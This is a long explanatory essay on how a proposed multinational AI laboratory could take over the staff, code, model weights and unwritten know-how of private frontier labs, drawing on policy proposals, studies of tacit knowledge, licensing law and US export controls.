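# Moving staff, code and know-how from private AI laboratories into a joint international laboratory

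## Proposals for a joint laboratory and what it would have to take over

A joint AI laboratory would develop advanced AI on behalf of several states, which would own or oversee it. The usual model is CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva that European states built and still run together, and supporters often call the idea a "CERN for AI". Some of them want to end a race between companies that gives each one a reason to cut corners on safety. Others want their countries to depend less on a few American and Chinese firms.

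Comparing a joint AI laboratory with CERN hides the difficulty of obtaining expertise that private companies hold. Miles Brundage points out in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that nuclear technology began inside governments, whereas AI is "born" private. The skill of training the best models is in frontier laboratories, the companies that can train some of the world's most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To match them, a joint laboratory would have to acquire what they have or build it again.

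The newest European attempt, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), would again build a new research laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's press release, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the partners will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create the laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reported that it will be a non-profit body and that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* put the initial funding at over €1 billion and the expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

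### What the proposals do with existing companies

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, go furthest. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Under their treaty, only MAGIC would be allowed to train models above a set amount of computing power, and member states would make cloud-computing firms block larger training runs by anyone else. Companies could still make narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans. MAGIC would attract staff with money, reputation and exclusive access to the largest computers. Staff would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses that applied after they left.

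Hausenloy and colleagues do not explain how a company's team or code would reach the consortium. The consortium would need an answer from the start, because they want it to begin by experimenting with the largest existing models, most of which belong to companies. The ban would probably help with recruitment, since a company that may no longer train frontier models has little reason to keep the people who train them. But someone hired through a job advertisement would bring only their own knowledge, leaving behind the company's code and data and most of their colleagues.

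Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has a slower plan that keeps companies involved throughout. A small and growing group of companies and countries would first work together on secure chips and data centres, perhaps sharing a site and its guards while each company keeps its own chips. They would then do joint safety research, with companies testing one another's models. Finally, they would pool computing power, engineers and algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for getting more ability out of the same amount of computing. They would take turns raising their commitments. One company might put in 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then go to 3%.

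Brundage argues for pooling because companies are fairly often surprised by what their rivals publish, which suggests that each knows things the others do not. He also warns that if everyone in the project knows every secret, one leaker can hand all of them to an outside rival. He therefore suggests a trial of splitting the secrets among teams, but concedes that this may prove "a bridge too far". Forbidding people with different know-how to talk would also lose part of the benefit of bringing them together. Among other questions, Brundage leaves open whether the project would be a government agency or a non-profit, whether it would start from scratch or build on the existing industry, and who would get to sell the results. He says the whole idea has a low "policy readiness level".

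In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought this would happen once officials saw the technology as a military matter. He expected the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), perhaps through a joint venture with the government and the large cloud companies. This might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He also expected allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to join. In early December 2026 the laboratories are still separate companies, though the dates he gave have not passed.

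Aschenbrenner says little about the transfer itself. The core research team, which he puts at a few hundred people, would move to a secure location, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. He leaves the rest as "a story for another day". He does accept that signing the merger would not be enough, since he says the government would need a couple of years' notice, partly to build a merged laboratory that functions.

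The fourth proposal is a European one, *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. It describes a new institution that would hire its own staff and be controlled by its member countries, with companies in an advisory role. The think tank favours an EU legal form called a Joint Undertaking, partly because it permits salaries that can compete with industry. It cites EuroHPC, the EU's existing joint undertaking for supercomputers, as a warning. In 2023 EuroHPC recruited only 21 additional people, for a total of 36, and blamed its small administrative staff and the difficulty of finding rare specialists.

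Of the four, this blueprint deals most fully with how staff would arrive, which is easier when there are no existing staff to take over. Companies could lend staff or data to a particular programme in return for part of the intellectual property. The blueprint would keep some work in-house, such as scaling up large models, arguing that it needs dedicated teams who stay together and build up knowledge over years. The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. EFAI will use public computing capacity, so its initial billion or so is better compared with the remaining €5–10 billion, and is still a small fraction of that.

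*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of the US, its allies and private firms. Existing developers could be "fully integrated" into the partnership, which would get the most advanced chips first. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* is unusual in specifying what companies would get in return for contributing staff and intellectual property: a share of revenue and long-term purchase contracts. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a proposal for middle-sized "bridge powers", uses both the aircraft maker Airbus and CERN as models. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", a US-led project modelled on the organisation that set up the first global satellite network.

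*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the versions of a joint laboratory likely to happen would do little for safety, and that a pause followed by a merger of all the companies would do a lot but is probably unrealistic. It favours a treaty with red lines and an inspectorate, on the premise that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than research. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also cautions that a single global project would need a perhaps unprecedented degree of coordination between states. Company heads are not all hostile to the idea, however. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he had always dreamed of the laboratories collaborating "in a scientific way" as AGI came near (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

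### What a frontier laboratory consists of

The best-known part is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone who has that file and suitable chips can run the model.

Besides the weights, there is the codebase, which is all the software the laboratory uses to prepare data and to train, test and serve its models. The training recipe consists of the data mix, the settings, the order of steps and the checks along the way. Some of it is in the code and some in internal notes. The company may have gathered its data from the web, bought it, paid specialists to write it or generated it with earlier models. If it bought the data, the supplier's contract may forbid passing it on.

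Computing clusters are the part that a state can most readily buy for itself, but they are expensive. The Centre for Future Generations estimated in early 2025 that €400 million would buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's leading chips. At the time, private companies were building clusters of more than 100,000. Many laboratories also rent their computing from a cloud provider, so taking over one of them would not automatically include the machines.

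That leaves the workforce, which now consists of people and AI agents. A fairly small core of the researchers and engineers decides what to train and how. The agents are programs built on the company's own models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they now write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Because they run on the weights and inside the codebase, they can, unlike engineers, in principle be moved by copying.

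A laboratory's knowledge can also be divided into codified and tacit. Codified knowledge is what an outsider can read in documents, code, data or logs. Tacit knowledge is the know-how that people use but have not written down, and sometimes cannot. If a training run starts to behave oddly in its third week, the log of the run is codified knowledge, but an experienced engineer's sense that this problem will pass, while a similar one last spring ruined the model, may well be tacit. The team's memory of which promising ideas it tried and dropped may also be tacit, if nobody recorded the failures. Some tacit knowledge can become codified when people have the time and a reason to write it down.

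### Having a model and being able to make the next one

A model is easy to copy because its weights are, as Brundage puts it, "just a list of numbers", which is also why people worry about their security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their weights unless the government helps them. A company willing to share its weights could easily give a copy to a joint laboratory, which could then run the model, adapt it to new uses and offer it to its member states.

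A joint laboratory that took over only a finished model might not be able to make a better one, and its copy would quickly lose value. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3, which came out within months of each other. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, o1 solved 2% of the problems and o3 solved 25%. Later models have scored far higher than both. A laboratory that had taken over only o1 would have had an outdated model within a year or so.

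To train a successor model, a laboratory has to choose the data, the settings and the size of the run, notice early when something is going wrong, and decide whether to stop. A wrong choice can waste weeks on a cluster that costs billions. Some of these choices are written in the training recipe, but others depend on people who have made them before, so a newcomer with a complete set of files might still be months behind.

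AI agents are the strongest reason to doubt this. If a model can write the training code, run the experiments and read the results, then a copy of it can do much of the work of the staff who would build its successor. Aschenbrenner expected laboratory employees to be mostly automated by the time AI became powerful enough to threaten governments. To the extent that he is right, know-how becomes easier to move, and the part that stays hard to move shrinks towards the judgement of the people who direct the agents and whatever those people never told them. None of the four proposals addresses how small that part already is, which matters a great deal.

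### Five routes

Besides hiring people one at a time on the open market, a joint laboratory can bring in a company's abilities in five main ways. They are listed here in order of how intact they leave the company, starting with the most intact.

1. Licence. The company keeps its staff and its business, and gives the joint laboratory the right to use its weights, code or recipes.
2. Secondment. The company lends employees for a fixed time and remains their employer. The staff contributions in the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint could work this way.
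3. Operator contract. An existing company runs a programme that a public body owns or pays for. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin points in this direction.
4. Merger. Companies combine by agreement, with one another or with the joint laboratory, and stop being separate firms. Brundage's gradual pooling might end here, after passing through looser arrangements.
5. Compulsory acquisition. A state takes the company or its assets without the owners' consent, usually with compensation. Governments may have strong powers short of this. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US Defense Production Act, on a literal reading, might let the president force contracts on AI companies and steer scarce chips to a government project, though lawyers dispute how far that would work in practice.

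The list is ordered by what happens to the company, which can differ from what happens to the working team. An operator contract may leave a team at the same desks with the same tools, while a friendly merger of two laboratories may break up both teams. Options further down the list also don't necessarily transfer more knowledge. A licence can cover everything a company has written down but leave out what its engineers know and haven't recorded. Compulsory acquisition can take in every file and server, but in peacetime the engineers can generally resign.

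## Finding out what a laboratory knows but has not written down

Before a joint laboratory can sensibly choose among the five routes, it needs a list of everything that goes into training a model, showing which parts are in files, which parts only certain people know, and who those people are. If nearly everything is in files, a licence may be enough. Otherwise the joint laboratory has to bring in those people as well, or accept a delay while its own staff learn what they know.

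Companies already keep records of their servers, contracts and code, so these are easy to list. Tacit knowledge is harder because people are bad at listing what they know. An engineer who tries will probably remember a few tricks and leave out the habits she no longer notices. An interviewer would do better to go through the last few training runs and ask what went wrong, who spotted it, and how they knew what to do.

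Frontier laboratories publish nothing this detailed. The closest public records come from two developers of much smaller models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. The largest has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. Ai2 released the data, the code for preparing it and for training and testing the models, the logs, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open AI software, covers SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters. It describes the company's mistakes as well as its recipe, and developers publish their mistakes less often than their recipes.

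Ai2 trained on 1,024 chips and Hugging Face on 384, far fewer than the largest companies were using by then. Some problems appear only in larger training runs, so a frontier laboratory probably has more unwritten know-how than these two records suggest.

### The parts of a training programme

| Part | Usually in files | Often only in people |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Datasets, filtering code, the share of each source | Why those shares, and which sources disappointed |
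| Architecture (the layout of the network) | Model code | Which alternatives the team tried, and at what size |
| Settings | Configuration files | How close a setting is to causing a failure |
| Long runs and repairs | Logs, alerts, checkpoints | What an odd curve means, and when to restart |
| Post-training (turning a text predictor into an assistant) | Example conversations, scripts | A sense that the model is behaving strangely |
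| Evaluation | Tests and scores | Which scores to trust |

SmolLM3's configuration file shows that computer code made up 10% of the data in its first stage of training, but not how Hugging Face arrived at that figure. The team began with 25%, following a published recommendation, and the model got significantly worse on English tests. At 10%, the English scores were no better than with no code at all, but the team kept the code because it wanted a model that could program. A newcomer with only the file might well repeat the 25% experiment. Ai2 made this kind of rediscovery easier than most developers do. It released both the 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments) used in the main training stage and the pool of 9 trillion from which it drew them, so outsiders can try other mixes.

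A model's architecture is probably the easiest part to move, because the code describes it completely and developers often borrow designs from one another. According to Hugging Face, the Chinese model Kimi K2 started from the design of another, DeepSeek-V3. But the reasons for a design can be specific to the team that chose it. SmolLM3 uses a "dense" network, in which every part works on every token, partly because the team's training software did not yet support the main alternative and partly because the model had to fit on phones. A joint laboratory with its own software and large data centres would have no reason to copy that choice, but its staff would know this only if someone explained why the choice was made.

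Settings are numbers such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. They are easy to copy, but the copy doesn't show how much margin of safety they include. Hugging Face found that a learning rate slightly above the one it used did slightly better in short trials, but rejected it as too risky for a run of several weeks. The team also tried Muon, a newer optimiser (the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights). When properly tuned, Muon beat the standard optimiser on a 1-billion-parameter model, but it kept failing at 3 billion, so the team went back to the standard one. They later found a bug in their software that may have caused those failures, though they have not confirmed it. So even an honest note that "Muon is unstable at this size" might be wrong, and only someone who remembered that the bug was found after the failures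 would know to doubt it.

The two records differ most on long runs. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to testing, including crashes, restarts and "other engineering concerns". The last stage took five days, at least one of which was lost to instability. The logs are public, but the paper doesn't describe how the staff handled each crash. The 56 days also exclude the time the team spent working out the training recipe on smaller models.

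Hugging Face tells the repair story in full. Within hours of launch, training speed collapsed. The shared storage system was nearly full and kept removing parts of the 24-terabyte dataset while the run was using them, so the team copied the data onto each machine. The speed still dropped at intervals. They reproduced the drops on a single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware, and traced them to a program that fed data to the model and built an index that grew with the planned length of the run. They replaced it with an older program. (The playbook prints the settings for the long and short test runs under each other's labels, a slip that is easy to catch only because the numbers are so far apart.)

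Then the loss, the measure of the model's error, began to look noisier. This reminded the team of a bug from some years earlier, when their code had shuffled documents but not the passages within them. They checked, found a similar fault, and reshuffled the data in about an hour. The last problem appeared two days into the relaunched run. The loss curve looked fine, but the new model was doing worse on tests than its smaller predecessor had at the same point. The team compared the two setups and found that the software had given the same random starting numbers to both halves of a model split across chips. They fixed it within a day and started again, after already training on a trillion tokens.

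None of these faults had shown up clearly in the short trials. The logs recorded the storage delays, so files alone would have helped with some of the faults. But finding the shuffling fault quickly depended on somebody's memory, and finding the last one depended on having the old model's checkpoints and knowing how good the new model should have been by that point. An inventory should therefore list the checkpoints of old and abandoned models, the people who have looked after a run at night, and how many runs each of them has been through. Hugging Face describes training as learning by doing, and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year.

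In post-training, computing power can replace some of what people remember. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of this stage is less developed, so they ran each step several times with different settings. For one step they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. A newcomer with enough chips could do the same. It is harder to replace people who notice odd behaviour. At Hugging Face, a formatting bug deleted the custom instructions from every training conversation, and the model tended to switch character halfway through a chat. Staff found the bug by talking to the model. Fixing it did not change the test scores, so a team that relied on them would have missed it.

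Evaluation involves more judgement than its tables of numbers show. Ai2 ran a clustering program on 23,000 scores from 70 outside models to sort its tests into groups. Ettinger and colleagues then set the cut-off and moved some tests between groups by hand, and dropped those that were too noisy to guide decisions. Hugging Face admits that it rushed ahead before many of its post-training tests existed, and one of them arrived only days before release. Tunstall, who worked on SmolLM3's post-training, says that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. He makes this claim in the abstract of a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, posted on a CERN website.

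Frontier laboratories seem to have the same problem, at greater expense. The blogger jhallard, who has a few years' experience on the technical side of one, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026) that the leading laboratories have no well-defined recipe, that staff make critical choices under time pressure by "reading the tea leaves", and that experiments sometimes succeed for reasons nobody can explain. In those cases there is no hidden knowledge to record in an inventory, and a company that repeated its own run from scratch might do worse too.

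### Why written instructions fall short

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which he summed up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. The best-known study of how tacit knowledge affects a new technology is *The TEA Set*, by the sociologist Harry Collins (1974). It follows a gas laser, announced by a Canadian defence laboratory in 1970, that worked at ordinary air pressure. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed staff at five more in North America.

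Nobody Collins spoke to had got the laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or one laboratory had sent staff to the other. Of the twelve transfers of know-how that he mapped, four involved somebody moving for a long period. Middlemen did not help unless they had built the laser themselves. Collins twice heard of people who failed after learning from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

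Secrecy explains part of this, because the universities saw one another as rivals. Some answered every question a visitor asked but volunteered nothing. A company facing a takeover it dislikes could do the same without breaking any agreement. But the laboratories with working lasers often did not know which details mattered. One source gave out the equations for shaping the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be very precise. One laboratory tried to meet that standard and could not make them. Two others built working lasers with rougher electrodes, one using templates and a file, the other using lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that the laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

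In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins gives an example of the opposite mistake. The circuit diagram for a laser was correct but did not show distances, so builders who had only the diagram naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Builders who had seen a working laser would put up a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

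Collins conceded that he had picked a field that suited his thesis, since the laser was new and few people had learned the skills as students. A program, unlike a laser, can be copied exactly, but a training run also depends on the machines. Hugging Face's first fault, for example, came from its storage system. Another laboratory running the same code on its own machines might never have had that fault, but would have had others.

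Collins's later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), examines measurements of how long a sapphire crystal rings after being set vibrating. A Moscow group had reported very high values for about 20 years before anyone in the West could match them. A Glasgow team matched them in 1999, after a week in Moscow and two week-long visits from a Russian colleague. A member of that team then repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present. This is encouraging for a joint laboratory that can borrow only a few people, because an outsider who had learned the skill could take it to another laboratory.

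In the same paper, Collins sorts tacit knowledge, broadly defined, into five kinds. They work well as a checklist for the inventory because each needs a different remedy.

- Concealed knowledge is what people hold back, or what a journal has no room to print. Contracts and pay can bring out most of it.
- With mismatched salience, the expert doesn't realise that the newcomer needs to hear something, and the newcomer doesn't know to ask. It usually comes out when they watch each other work.
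- Ostensive knowledge is what someone has to point at or demonstrate. A screen recording of an engineer reading a loss curve might capture some of it.
- Unrecognised knowledge consists of habits that matter without anyone noticing. Interviews will not reveal these, but a newcomer's failure might.
- Uncognised knowledge is like the ability to speak one's own language correctly without knowing how. People acquire it only by working alongside others who have it.

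Some tacit knowledge becomes routine over time. Collins notes that scientists learn to explain it as they understand their field better, or build equipment that makes it unnecessary. Shared training software makes some of it unnecessary in AI, because a team that adopts the software also gets other people's bug fixes.

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur reached a similar conclusion about software in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), though he did not use the word "tacit". He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with the world, which he called its theory, and that the code and documents are by-products. Someone who has the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why it is as it is, and can see how best to fit in a change. Naur thought this last ability depends on noticing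 similarities that nobody can reduce to rules, much as people recognise faces or tunes.

His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A second group wanted to extend the first group's compiler, and received the full code, the design notes and the first group's personal advice. Several times the second group proposed a patch that would have spoiled the design, although the design already had a way to do the job, which the documents discussed at length. The first group saw the problem at once. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without that advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

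Naur said that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and gives useful results. The death shows only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. He called it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone, and advised a new team to start afresh. A codebase moved to a joint laboratory without the people who wrote it might therefore run well for months, and everyone might think the transfer had succeeded.

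Naur's "strictly impossible" seems too strong. He relied on two cases that he knew first-hand or had heard about, and programmers sometimes take over abandoned code. His weaker claim, that working beside the original programmers is much faster and safer, fits the laser and sapphire studies well.

### How many people have to leave

Software engineers measure this kind of dependence with the "truck factor", the smallest number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck, or quit, before a project got into serious trouble. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) describes the usual way to estimate it. A program scores how well each developer knows each file, compared with the others who worked on it. The truck factor is the size of the smallest group of developers who are the main authors of at least half the files.

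*Myth* (2024) reviews studies that found most open-source projects depend on very few people by this measure. One of them followed 18 projects and found that every core developer took at least one break, and that 45% stopped contributing for at least a year. Developers who had left had a 35% to 55% chance of coming back.

A project can survive losing these people. For *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), researchers asked developers whether their project would be in trouble without its main authors. Developers of 24 systems (39%) agreed. Most of those who disagreed said that somebody else could take over, and two of the projects studied had already survived such a loss. A third, an Android app, had not. One GitHub employee had written 78% of its files, and GitHub no longer maintains it. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* counts a project as a survivor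 if it attracts new main developers who take over its maintenance.

These figures are only a rough guide to a frontier laboratory. Anyone can read open-source code and start contributing, but a company's rivals have never seen its codebase, so replacements would be harder to find. A company can, however, pay people to stay. Counting files also misses most of the knowledge that mattered in the SmolLM3 case, because a list of authors doesn't show who remembers an old shuffling bug.

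A joint laboratory would learn more by asking, for each row of the table above, who could do the job alone next week. If only one person could, that person should start teaching someone else before any transfer begins. The teams involved may be small. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now carry out the main training stage of a model like Meta's Llama 3. A group that small would be easy to move, but one resignation could remove a third or half of it.

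### The rebuild test

Interviews and truck factors rely on people's opinions of what they know. A rebuild test checks the documents directly by asking engineers who did not write a system to reproduce its results from the documents alone. Hugging Face has tried something related with a project to reproduce part of the pipeline behind the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, without being part of the company that built it. With a company's consent, a joint laboratory could run a stricter version in roughly these steps.

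1. Choose a model that the company has already trained, small enough to train again in a few weeks. A referee keeps the original logs and scores, and the test team does not see them.
2. Give the team the code, data, settings and notes, and cut off contact with the original authors. Collins's laser builders show why this matters. One American group had an unusually detailed article, with part numbers, and still began by phoning its authors.
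3. Agree on the pass criteria before anyone starts.
4. Have the team send the referee every question it would like to ask the authors. The referee records the questions and holds back the answers until the team has been stuck for an agreed time, perhaps two days. Each question that needs an answer goes into the inventory.
5. Launch a full-size run on the joint laboratory's own cluster and watch it for several days. SmolLM3's four faults all appeared within hours or days of a launch, after shorter trials had failed to expose them, so a partial run can catch a good deal.
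6. Correct the documents and repeat the test with new people, since the first team now knows too much.

The first pass criterion is that the new model's loss curve and test scores fall within the range the original team gets when it repeats its own run with different random numbers. Without that range, nobody can tell a failed rebuild from bad luck. The new team should also use at most a set multiple, perhaps double, of the original time and computing power. Naur's work suggests that the new team should make a change the original team did not plan for, such as adding a language, and that the original team should agree that it fits the design. Finally, the referee can plant a fault like the duplicated random numbers and see whether the new team finds it.

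Some signs of failure appear even when the scores match. The team may have copied a setting that nobody can explain, or relied on an internal service that the joint laboratory won't have. The model may score well but behave strangely in conversation, so somebody should talk to it at length. Veterans of a rival laboratory may pass the test by filling gaps in the written material from their own experience, so the testers should be the kind of people the joint laboratory can hire.

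None of this is expensive for a project that might cost tens of billions of euros. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the 56 days of computing behind their largest model cost $2.75 million, at $2 per chip-hour. A joint laboratory could practise on Olmo 3 before it has a deal with any company, because the logs are public and Ai2 released smaller samples of the data for cheaper experiments. The worst time to run the test is after the original staff have left, because nobody will be there to answer the questions it raises.

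### Whether AI agents make know-how less tacit

The inventory could become much shorter because AI agents now do so much of the coding. An engineer who fixes a fault may leave one line of explanation, while an agent can leave a complete record of its instructions, the commands it ran and the attempts that failed. If such a record had included Hugging Face's old shuffling bug, an agent could have found the bug by searching, without anyone having to remember it. Agents can also read a whole codebase, answer questions about it and propose changes. A good enough agent would be evidence against Naur's view that a program's theory is "inextricably bound to human beings".

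To get this benefit, a joint laboratory would have to copy the logs, the standing instructions that staff have written for the agents, and the model the agents run on. A deal that covered the code but not the model might leave the joint laboratory with a very large codebase that none of its staff or AI agents had worked on.

On the other hand, people may stop learning the code when agents write it for them. There may then be nobody at the company who can explain why part of it is written the way it is, and by Naur's standard that part would be dead even while the company was still running it. The truck factor also becomes hard to estimate, since the name on a file may belong to someone who only looked briefly at an agent's work before approving it. Logs mostly record what agents did after someone gave them a task, and may contain little about why the research lead chose that task or which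 results she privately distrusted.

The blogger jhallard mostly argues that governments will struggle to coerce frontier laboratories, because the most valuable know-how is tacit and the people who have it can leave. Near the end of the essay, however, the author argues that this leverage is shrinking as automation reaches support, operations and finance, then software engineering, and control moves up to a small group of executives. On this view, a laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but one with 15 executives overseeing automated research looks more like a defence contractor, which governments know how to handle. The author isn't sure it will go that far, because the last 50 people may have judgement that no machine can copy and might keep their leverage indefinitely.

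The essay contains no measurements and dates from early 2026, and agents have improved since. The direction of its argument seems right to the extent that work has moved from people to agents. But staff can lose leverage as a group while the few who remain matter more individually. If 15 people hold the knowledge that 200 used to hold, a joint laboratory has fewer people to persuade, but far fewer others to rely on if three of them refuse.

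Companies will differ in how far this has gone, and the rebuild test can measure it. One team would get only the files, and a second team would also get a copy of the company's agents and their logs. If only the second team passed, most of the missing know-how would be in the agents and logs, which the joint laboratory can copy. If both teams failed on the same questions, the people who direct the agents would probably know the answers, and the referee's list would show what to ask them.

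## Licensing code and training recipes without moving the people

Licensing is the least disruptive of the five routes because nobody has to change jobs or countries. Whether the joint laboratory could then train its own models depends on what the contract covers and how much help the licensor provides.

### What the contract would cover

Most of the items are files: weights, code, data, and logs of training runs and AI agents. The licence should list any datasets the company may not pass on, so that the joint laboratory can approach the suppliers itself. Logs of failed runs are easy to forget because the company has no commercial use for them, but they may keep a newcomer from repeating the failures.

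The company also has to grant legal rights, mainly to patents and trade secrets. A patent gives its owner exclusive use of an invention, usually for 20 years, in return for publishing a description of it. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and the law protects it only while the owner keeps it secret. Most of a training recipe probably consists of trade secrets, so the company will care a great deal about who may see it. If the laboratory has seven or ten member states, each government is likely to ask for a copy.

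A joint laboratory would want one permission specific to AI, which is to train its own models on the answers of a company's model. Companies' standard terms usually forbid customers to train competing models this way, but it is one of the quickest ways to learn from a strong model.

The contract should then oblige the company to do three things that files can't do.

- Answer questions. The contract should name the engineers, set their hours and require quick replies while a run is in progress, since a stalled cluster is expensive.
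- Train staff. The joint laboratory's engineers could sit in on one of the company's live runs, including the nights.
- Send updates. A licence for a single version would soon be out of date, so it should cover bug fixes and new versions for several years.

Withholding part of the fee until the joint laboratory passes the rebuild test would help with all three, because a company paid in full on delivery of the files has little reason to mention what they leave out.

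### Why secrets are harder to take than patents

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property lets a government authorise the use of a patent without the owner's consent, on conditions that include payment. Such a compulsory licence removes the threat of a lawsuit. It is fairly easy to arrange because the patent office has already published the invention, so the owner doesn't have to do anything further.

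The agreement has no equivalent procedure for trade secrets. A state would have to force the company to reveal them, would struggle to tell whether the company had revealed everything, and couldn't reverse the disclosure if a court later ruled against the state. In the United States the government might also have to pay, since the Supreme Court held in 1984 that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution. A court can order an engineer to answer a question, but the joint laboratory has to know which question to ask, and some of Collins's laser builders volunteered nothing even when they weren't being forced to talk.

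### Export rules on know-how

The company's consent would not be enough either, because teaching a foreigner can count as exporting. Many of the leading laboratories are American, so the most important rules are those of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of commercial technology. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident.

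Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release can include a conversation or letting someone look at equipment that reveals how it works. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a US national laboratory, adds hands-on training on controlled equipment. US citizens, green-card holders and people with protected status fall outside the rule, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*. If an engineer in California explains a controlled method to a French colleague without any of these statuses, the law treats this as an export to France. If the joint laboratory's staff are mostly foreign, answering their questions and training them would raise this issue every day.

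Whether the engineer needs a government licence depends on the technology and the country, and for AI models the answer has changed. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a control category for certain model weights. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, which also removed the category for weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

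The Commerce Department can act quickly without a general rule. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included foreigners on Anthropic's own staff in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, and switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted the company's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" for one of the models, Mythos 5. It then withdrew the letter, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

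The law firm Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to apply a requirement worldwide to every foreign person, and a customer with employees in Canada has challenged the requirement in court. But a letter imposing a similar requirement, even for two weeks, could stop most of a joint laboratory's staff from working with an American company's model. The treaty creating the laboratory should therefore include a standing US authorisation for staff from member states, covering conversations and training as well as files.

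Remote use might avoid some of this. For years BIS took the view that a foreigner who uses software on a US server, without downloading it or receiving any code, has not received an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The June letter departed from that view. The November rule narrows the view for computing power by requiring a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that will supply large amounts of computing to firms based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. A joint laboratory with Chinese members would have to take these changes into account. Remote use also teaches very little about how to make a model.

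### The German chemical patents and the plant at Sheffield

The best-measured case of compulsory licensing began when the United States entered the First World War in 1917. German firms dominated the making of dyes and many drugs, and they held American patents on them. That October, the Trading with the Enemy Act let the government seize those patents and license them to American firms.

Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, measured the result using nearly 130,000 chemical inventions. They compared narrow fields in which American firms had received licences with fields in which they hadn't, before and after the seizure. Licensing raised invention by Americans by 20%. Comparing fields controls for changes that affected the whole industry, such as tariffs on foreign chemicals. The extra patents came mostly in the late 1920s and the 1930s, so American chemists seem to have needed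 years of practice before they could build on the licensed inventions.

The patent owners don't seem to have stopped inventing either. In a companion study of German patents, Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that compulsory licensing was associated with 28% more invention in Germany. If an AI company warns that a forced licence would end its research, it would have to explain why its case is different. It might be able to, since a few months' lead is worth more in AI than it was in dyes.

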